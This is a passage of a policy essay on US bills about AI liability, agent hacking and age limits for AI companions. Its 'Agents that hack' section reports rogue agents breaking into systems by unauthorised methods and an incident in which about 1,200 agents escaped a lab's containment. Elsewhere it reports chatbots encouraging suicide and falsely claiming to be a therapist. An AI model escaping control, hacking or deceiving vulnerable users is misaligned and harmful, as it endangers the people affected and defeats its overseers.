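Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, disliked both senators' reasoning but was glad that Cruz had objected. In Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, he pointed out that Section 230 protects anyone who hosts or passes on another person's speech, including individual users, so it is not a special deal for large companies. He added that the journalist had prodded the Microsoft chatbot for a long time before it declared its love, and that it was hard to see what the journalist could have sued for. Both points are right, but the first is more important because Hawley presented his bill as an attack on "Big Tech" although it did not exempt small websites.

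Masnick is less persuasive about suicide. He thought it "a huge leap" to hold a chatbot responsible for a death and worried that liability would leave troubled teenagers with fewer places to turn. That worry is reasonable, but whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death depends on the facts, which courts can examine. Hawley was also wrong about the courts when he told the Senate that a parent could do nothing in court about a chatbot that had recommended suicide to a child. Ten months later, a mother in Florida sued over her son's death, although Congress had not changed the law.

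### Is a chatbot a product or speech?

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the app was a defective product, designed to seem human and offered to children without adequate safeguards. When the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, it argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations as free speech, and did not rely on Section 230.

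Product liability, the responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by a product's defects, does not usually extend to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. If publishers had to guarantee the accuracy of every book, they would print far fewer. A chatbot that gives bad advice resembles the guide in some ways, but it also resembles a machine that lacks a safety feature.

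In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about ideas the characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The distinction between design and ideas is sensible but hard to apply. The lack of an age check is clearly a design issue. A tendency to encourage suicidal users could fall on either side, since the company chose the training that produced it but the harm comes through words.

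Reason expected *Garcia* and a similar case against OpenAI to help decide whether AI companies owe users a duty of care, but in January 2026 the family agreed to settle with Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, before trial. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts can reject. This supports Hawley's argument for a statute, even though the case disproved his claim that parents could not sue.

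The lawsuits may also have changed the product. In November 2025, while *Garcia* and other cases were pending, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and Congress were pressing the company too, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Hawley could cite it as a case of legal pressure making a product safer, while Masnick could point to the many teenagers who had come to no harm and lost something they valued.

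### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, while *Garcia* was still undecided. The bill would resolve part of the question by classifying AI systems as products nationwide. Injured people could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, and so could the US attorney general and state attorneys general. They could sue a developer for careless design, failing to warn of a foreseeable danger, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

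Deployers, the businesses that use someone else's AI, would face less liability under the bill. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, it would mainly have to pay when the injured person could not recover from the developer. A school that used a tutoring chatbot as intended could normally leave a lawsuit to its developer, but the school would be liable itself if it had retrained the chatbot to act as pupils' friend.

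LawAI, a legal research institute, has also recommended that Congress classify AI systems as products, make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, and consider limiting how powerful developers use contracts to shift responsibility to others. In a statement to senators, Arnold (2023) accepted that existing law would work well in some respects, but warned that courts decide only the cases before them and may be slow to respond. *Garcia*, for example, took more than a year and produced no binding answer.

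Reason objected that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools. It also quoted the bill's very broad definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". A chatbot could cause distress by giving an honest opinion of someone's marriage or novel. The user would still have to show that the developer had been careless or the product defective, so most such claims should fail. But a company might have its chatbot avoid painful subjects rather than pay to defend itself, and people who wanted to talk about grief or illness would then get less help. Limiting the bill to physical injury and severe psychological harm would remove much of this risk.

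Classing chatbots as products would not stop a company from raising the free speech defence that Character Technologies used, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment with an ordinary law. The bill would probably be safest in court when a lawsuit concerned age checks, warnings or the lack of a way to reach human help, and weakest when it concerned an opinion a chatbot had expressed.

*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, claimed that the bill would hold companies accountable "without stifling innovation". That is more of a promise than an argument, but Hawley did offer an argument on the Senate floor in 2023, when he said that Johnson & Johnson stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued. His point was that lawsuits can make a company fix a product without driving it out of business. But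 a manufacturer can remove asbestos without making its powder less useful, whereas an AI company may find it hard to prevent harmful conversations without losing some helpful ones.

### Agents that hack

The free speech objection hardly applies to Hawley's bill with Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, because breaking into a computer is not protected speech. The bill addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explained that a person who knowingly uses an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime, but a rogue agent may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. A company's guilt normally depends on the intent of particular employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. If none of them meant the agent to break in,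 prosecutors may have nobody to charge. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thought an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Hawley's plan, as Roll Call described it, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious, unjustified risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent to hack.

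*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described a lower standard for developers. They would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" covers carelessness, which is a normal basis for making a company pay compensation but a harsh one for sending somebody to prison. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail.

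OpenAI's July incident shows why the wording matters, since OpenAI both developed and operated the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that staff knew the agents might escape and attack other systems, and ran the test anyway. Under the lower standard, the prosecutor might only need to show that a competent laboratory would have known its agents could hack and would have contained them better. The lower standard would also be hard on developers of open-weight models, because users can remove safeguards after downloading a model. A court would have to decide which precautions are reasonable given that risk.

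At the hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued for the bill by calling AI agents "a product". He said that if a company makes an agent recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made the agent should be responsible. He complained that AI executives admitted their products were out of control and then denied responsibility. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley also rejected the executives' request for an exemption from antitrust law.

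Scott and Ernst both brought up the race with China, and Scott said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "to destroy our way of life". This is a weak objection to Hawley's bill with Murphy. A company that took sensible precautions could still develop its agents as fast as it liked, and it is hard to see how reckless attacks on American hospitals and banks would help the country compete.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the committee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could already support some cases, because centuries-old liability principles are "flexible and adaptable". He agreed that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases. But he wanted Congress to go further than Hawley in civil law, by letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute and by imposing strict liability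 for serious injuries or deaths linked to AI cyberattacks.

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm even if it wasn't careless. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, although the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The developer would owe the patient's family nothing under a recklessness or negligence rule, but would have to compensate them under Ohm's rule. Ohm's rule would give companies a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet require, and victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a lab. But it could also bankrupt a small developer over an accident that the developer couldn't have prevented. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would also hold developers responsible for harm despite reasonable care, so Hawley's plan is not the toughest in Congress.

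The Trump administration has also come to support lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", a view close to Hawley's. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubted that those laws were strong enough, and there are few precedents on how to divide blame between a developer and a user. The administration's support makes it hard to dismiss liability itself as hostile to innovation. Hawley and the administration mainly disagree about whether Congress needs to change the law first, and the problem of intent suggests that it does for criminal cases.

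### Which objections apply to which bill?

The complaint about small websites applies mainly to the 2023 bill, under which the homeowners' forum could have lost its protection just for providing an AI tool. Under the AI LEAD Act, the roofer would have to connect the harm to a defect in the tool, which would be hard if the tool only corrected grammar. The bill with Murphy would not affect the forum unless its AI hacked something. The fear of chilled speech applies to the first two bills. The 2023 bill gave websites a reason to delete what their users wrote, and the AI LEAD Act would give companies a reason to restrict what their chatbots say.

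The cost of litigation is a problem for all three bills. Defending a lawsuit takes a larger share of a start-up's money than of Google's, and none of the bills has a computing threshold like the one that exempts most small developers from the testing bill. The burden would be heaviest under the AI LEAD Act, which covers many ordinary products and kinds of harm. The bill with Murphy would affect far fewer companies, but a criminal charge is more frightening than a claim for damages, and a cautious start-up might give up on agents if it could not tell which precautions would protect it from prosecution.

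Cruz's demand for targeted liability was a good objection to the 2023 bill, which singled out a technology rather than a particular harm. It applies only partly to the AI LEAD Act, which requires a defect or a broken promise but defines harm too loosely. It is a weak objection to Hawley's bill with Murphy, which targets one kind of harm that is already a crime when a person does it deliberately. If Hawley keeps the recklessness standard for criminal cases, that bill would come close to what Cruz asked for in 2023.

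## Would a ban on AI companions for minors restrict speech and privacy?

Hawley's liability bills would let people sue after an AI product harms someone. The GUARD Act would instead bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions, so companies would have to check adults' ages too. Many critics published their objections before the Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill on 30 April 2026, so some of the objections concern rules that the bill no longer contains.

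### What the committee changed

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original bill and the committee's version.

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI companion | A chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like replies and is designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows lasting affection, engages with users' emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona while posing as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
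| Accounts and age checks | For users of all covered chatbots | For users of AI companions only |
| Under-18s | Banned from AI companions | Same |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Notice that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services | At the start and at regular intervals | Same |
| Sexual offence | Developing or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or gives them certain explicit material |
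| Self-harm and violence offence | Developing or offering a chatbot that encourages it in users of any age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

In reports of the vote, Northwestern University's Medill News Service wrote that every chatbot would have to verify its users' ages, while Roll Call wrote that only companions would. Roll Call was right, because the amended bill requires an account and an age check only for people "accessing an AI companion". The committee released the amendment after the meeting, so the mistake is understandable.

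However, a general chatbot could count as a companion because of the way it talks. Suppose a 16-year-old uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework, which would not require an age check. One evening she tells it that her boyfriend has left her. It replies with sympathy, and the next day it asks how she is feeling. The definition covers "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" if the chatbot simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. If a court decided that ChatGPT had done so, OpenAI would have to check every user's age and lock out minors. To avoid that risk, OpenAI might make ChatGPT colder or check everyone's age anyway.

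The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the narrower definition but had a similar worry about customer service chatbots that try to sound sympathetic. This example is weaker because the bill excludes chatbots that give only contextual replies and cannot discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose.

The two criminal offences apply to every covered chatbot, not just companions, and carry fines but no prison term. The libertarian Reason Foundation complained in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* that the original bill would punish design choices that merely made harm possible. The amendment addresses most of that complaint. A prosecutor would now have to show that a chatbot did engage minors sexually or push them towards self-harm or violence, and that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it. Reason Foundation also wanted the bill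 to protect developers from prosecution if they test their products and respond to the risks they find, but it still does not. Both groups wrote that state officials could enforce the fines, but the bill only lets states ask a court to order compliance.

### Adults' privacy and anonymity

In *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids' AI Use*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) argued that age verification is really identity verification. Adults would have to hand over a government ID or a face scan, and could no longer speak anonymously. Huddleston told Medill that this might deter political dissidents or people with questions about sensitive medical issues.

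The amendment removed much of this problem. Adults could ask a general chatbot about a rash or a protest without an age check, as long as the chatbot did not count as a companion. But exposure may harm companion users more, because they often talk about loneliness, sex or grief. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed an age check.

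Huddleston and Londoño also pointed to leaks. In October 2025, a breach at a company that checked ages for Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers, exposed the IDs of 70,000 users. The GUARD Act would require companies to collect only the data they need, encrypt it in transit, delete it once they no longer need it and never sell it. These rules are sensible, but they cannot prevent every breach. The bill would also require companies to re-verify users periodically. EFF pointed out in its criticism of the original version that this forces companies to either keep the data or collect it again.

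The committee made the checks less intrusive by adding more ways to pass them. A companion app could rely on age information from a user's bank, phone operating system or app store, provided it came from verified identification, so a small app might never handle a passport. EFF still objects that these methods depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack current ID or an account at a major bank. But the bill also allows "any other commercially reasonable method" that can establish adulthood with reasonable certainty. Software that estimates age from a face might qualify without revealing the user's name, although it would probably struggle to tell a 19-year-old from a 17-year-old.

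Some of the bill's supporters have doubts about privacy too. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, backed it in committee but raised "potential privacy and security risks" and suggested that senators could still improve the age checks.

### Minors' speech and the Constitution

Before the bill was amended, R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argued that it would violate the speech rights of both minors and adults. The First Amendment protects what people read and hear as well as what they say, and minors have much of that protection. A teenager could therefore challenge the ban on her own behalf, even though courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is its maker's speech.

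The best precedent for such a challenge is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. California offered studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court found that they showed correlation, not causation. The Court also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because players take part in the story. Chatbot users take part even more, so the same reasoning would count against Hawley's bill.

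*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is more helpful to Hawley. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that a law passes if it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court reasoned that because minors have no right to see such material, a state may make adults prove their age before they see it.

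*Paxton* gives good support to the GUARD Act's offence of exposing minors to sexual material, but much less to the companion ban, because a companion's conversation need not be sexual. A 15-year-old who acts out a detective story with a chatbot character is enjoying the kind of fiction that minors have a right to find in books and games. If that right extends to chatbots, the government cannot use *Paxton* to justify checking adults' ages under the ban.

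*The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, who argued that bans on companions restrict speech because of its content, so they are subject to strict scrutiny and cannot survive it. The piece was written just before the committee vote, but the amendment may have strengthened Barthold's argument, since the definition now depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies suggest "affection or attachment".

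Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, thinks the government would have a strong chance in court. He told Medill that AI companies would try the First Amendment defence that worked for social media companies, but that they have a weaker interest in what their chatbots say. This is plausible, because a social media site carries messages that people wrote, while nobody chooses a chatbot's individual sentences. The government could also argue that it is regulating the design of a product, as the judge in *Garcia* partly accepted. But Thayer's argument is about the companies' rights, so it is less convincing against a teenager who wants to keep using a harmless character.

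The government might have better evidence than California had in *Brown*, since chat records can show exactly what a chatbot told a particular child. It would still have to explain why it needed a complete ban when parental controls or the bill's own criminal offences might prevent the same harm. A parental exception would make the bill less restrictive, but it could also weaken the government's case. In *Brown*, the fact that any parent could buy the games for a child counted against California, because it suggested that the state did not think the games very dangerous.

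Huddleston and Londoño predicted that courts would "almost certainly" find the bill unconstitutional. That is too strong for the amended version. Parts of it look fairly safe, but the companion ban could easily fail. The committee added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

### Parents, useful tools and small companies

Parents could not let their children use a companion under either version of the bill. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the amended bill for treating a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. It argued that companions can serve as tutors, coaches or therapists and let young people practise social skills with less pressure. EFF gave the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up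 an AI storyteller for a young child.

The amendment does not answer this objection. The storyteller could well count as a companion, since it would be a persistent character in a continuing relationship with the child, and the bill makes no exception for it. ITIF is less convincing when it says that most young people treat companions as tools and do not confuse them with friends. It cites no evidence for this, and a child can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become dependent on it.

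The warnings about lost education are mostly out of date. Huddleston and Londoño noted that over half of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, and claimed that the bill would deny them tutors, language practice and a chatbot that helps customise a burrito. This was exaggerated even in April, because the original ban covered only companions and the bill excluded narrow tools. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Medill that an entire generation would miss out on AI skills. Under the amended bill, teenagers could still learn those skills from chatbots that were not companions.

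CEI applied the entrenchment argument to the original bill's age checks, and added that adults might trust small firms less with their IDs. The amendment has weakened this objection. A three-person company with a homework chatbot would no longer need to check ages, and a small companion app could use an app store's information to do so. But the homework company would still have to decide whether its chatbot was friendly enough to count as a companion, and could be fined $250,000 if it was wrong. EFF expects some small developers to block young users or remove conversational features.

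Critics also doubt that the ban would work. ITIF thinks young people can easily get around many age checks, and CEI fears they would move to worse sites that ignore the law. A determined teenager could download an open-weight model and run it as a companion at home. The ban could still protect children who would not try to get around it, but neither Hawley nor his critics have estimated how many would be protected.

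### Cruz's rival bill

Cruz called for changes to the GUARD Act immediately after voting for it. He said chatbots could be beneficial and praised the Alpha School in Texas, which he said had "produced extraordinary results using AI with kids". Medill presented this as an objection to a total ban on chatbots for children, which the amended bill would not impose. Schools could still use a plain maths tutor, but the bill has no exception for schools, so it might bar a tutor with a name and a cartoon personality that befriended its pupils.

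Two days earlier, Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced their own Senate bill, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act.

| Question | GUARD Act, as amended | CHATBOT Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces limits? | Under-18s, whom it bans from companions | Under-13s, who need a family account; 13- to 17-year-olds, who need a parent's consent |
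| Which products? | Companions, with notices on other general chatbots | Services whose main function is a general chatbot; educational tools are exempt |
| Are age checks compulsory? | Yes, for companions | No, but companies have duties if they know, or the circumstances imply, that a user is a minor |
| What can parents control? | Nothing | Time limits, alerts, the chatbot's memory and access to full conversations, through a family account |
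| What happens to state laws? | Those at least as protective stay in force | Those that conflict give way, but states may protect under-13s more strongly |

Cruz's bill directly addresses the complaint about parental choice, and it would not make adults prove their age. But a company that could face penalties for ignoring obvious signs that a user is a minor might start checking ages to be safe. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argued that platforms would end up collecting more sensitive data. The bill would also create a privacy problem that Hawley's does not, because a parent with a family account could read everything a 16-year-old had asked about sexuality or abuse at home. EFF opposes this bill too (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

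Neither bill would give companies a single national rule. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warned of a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with. Cruz's bill might override slightly more state law than it seems to, because it lets states set stricter rules for children but defines a child as someone under 13. A state that banned companions for 15-year-olds could therefore face a claim that its ban conflicted with the federal system of parental consent.

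### Hawley's replies

Hawley has relied most on the testimony of bereaved parents. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported several families' testimony to the committee. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's death, said a chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. Mathew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. Hawley called what the chatbots did "the worst kind of grooming" and said a human who behaved that way would be in jail.

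The testimony is strong evidence that the harm is real, and the comparison with a human groomer is a good defence of the criminal offences. It does not justify banning a harmless storytelling chatbot. The Raine case also shows a problem with the amendment. Adam used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and the more narrowly Hawley defines a companion, the less certain it is that the ban would cover ChatGPT. The offence of inducing a minor to commit suicide would still apply, but only if prosecutors could prove knowledge or recklessness.

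Hawley also described the families as "all engaged parents" who were unfairly blamed. This is the closest he has come to answering the argument for parental choice, since it implies that careful parents cannot protect their children on their own. That is a reasonable objection to leaving everything to families, but a weaker one to Cruz's approach, which would let parents read conversations they might otherwise never see.

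In committee, Hawley called the bill "a common sense, targeted, tailored effort" to protect children and families, PYMNTS reported. That description fits the amended bill much better than the original, which would have required every adult who used a general chatbot to verify their age. According to ITIF, Hawley also denies that the bill bans children from chatbots. He is right, except for general chatbots that act as companions. ITIF was wrong to describe the bill as a plan to keep children off chatbots "entirely".

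Hawley's complaint about a last-minute industry lobbying campaign is believable. *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Blumenthal warned the committee to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and that OpenAI praised Cruz's bill as a strong step towards a federal framework. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found technology companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. But the complaint does not answer any particular objection, and EFF can hardly be speaking for the industry, since it has attacked both Hawley's bill and the one OpenAI praised.

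Hawley does not appear to have replied to the concerns about adults' privacy or explained why parents should have no say. On the day of the vote, his office's summary, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), listed the companion ban, the notices and the criminal penalties, but not the age checks.

### What happened to the bills

Representatives Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version of the GUARD Act on the day of the Senate committee vote, according to *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Foushee's office. The House instead passed a broader children's online safety package on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported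 that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. The two chambers mainly disagreed over whether social media companies should owe young users a legal duty of care. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Cruz's committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on 5 August. By then, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the bill also required companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or helping them towards suicide, and to refer suicidal children to crisis services. The bill had support outside the industry as well, including from the American Federation of Teachers and Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian group.

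Neither chatbot bill appears to have reached a Senate floor vote by early December. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators had put a different bill by Hawley and Durbin into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. The Hawley-Durbin bill would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. If Congress passes the defence bill with that amendment, Hawley will have won part of his campaign to protect children online. The bill to ban AI companions for minors will still lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first.
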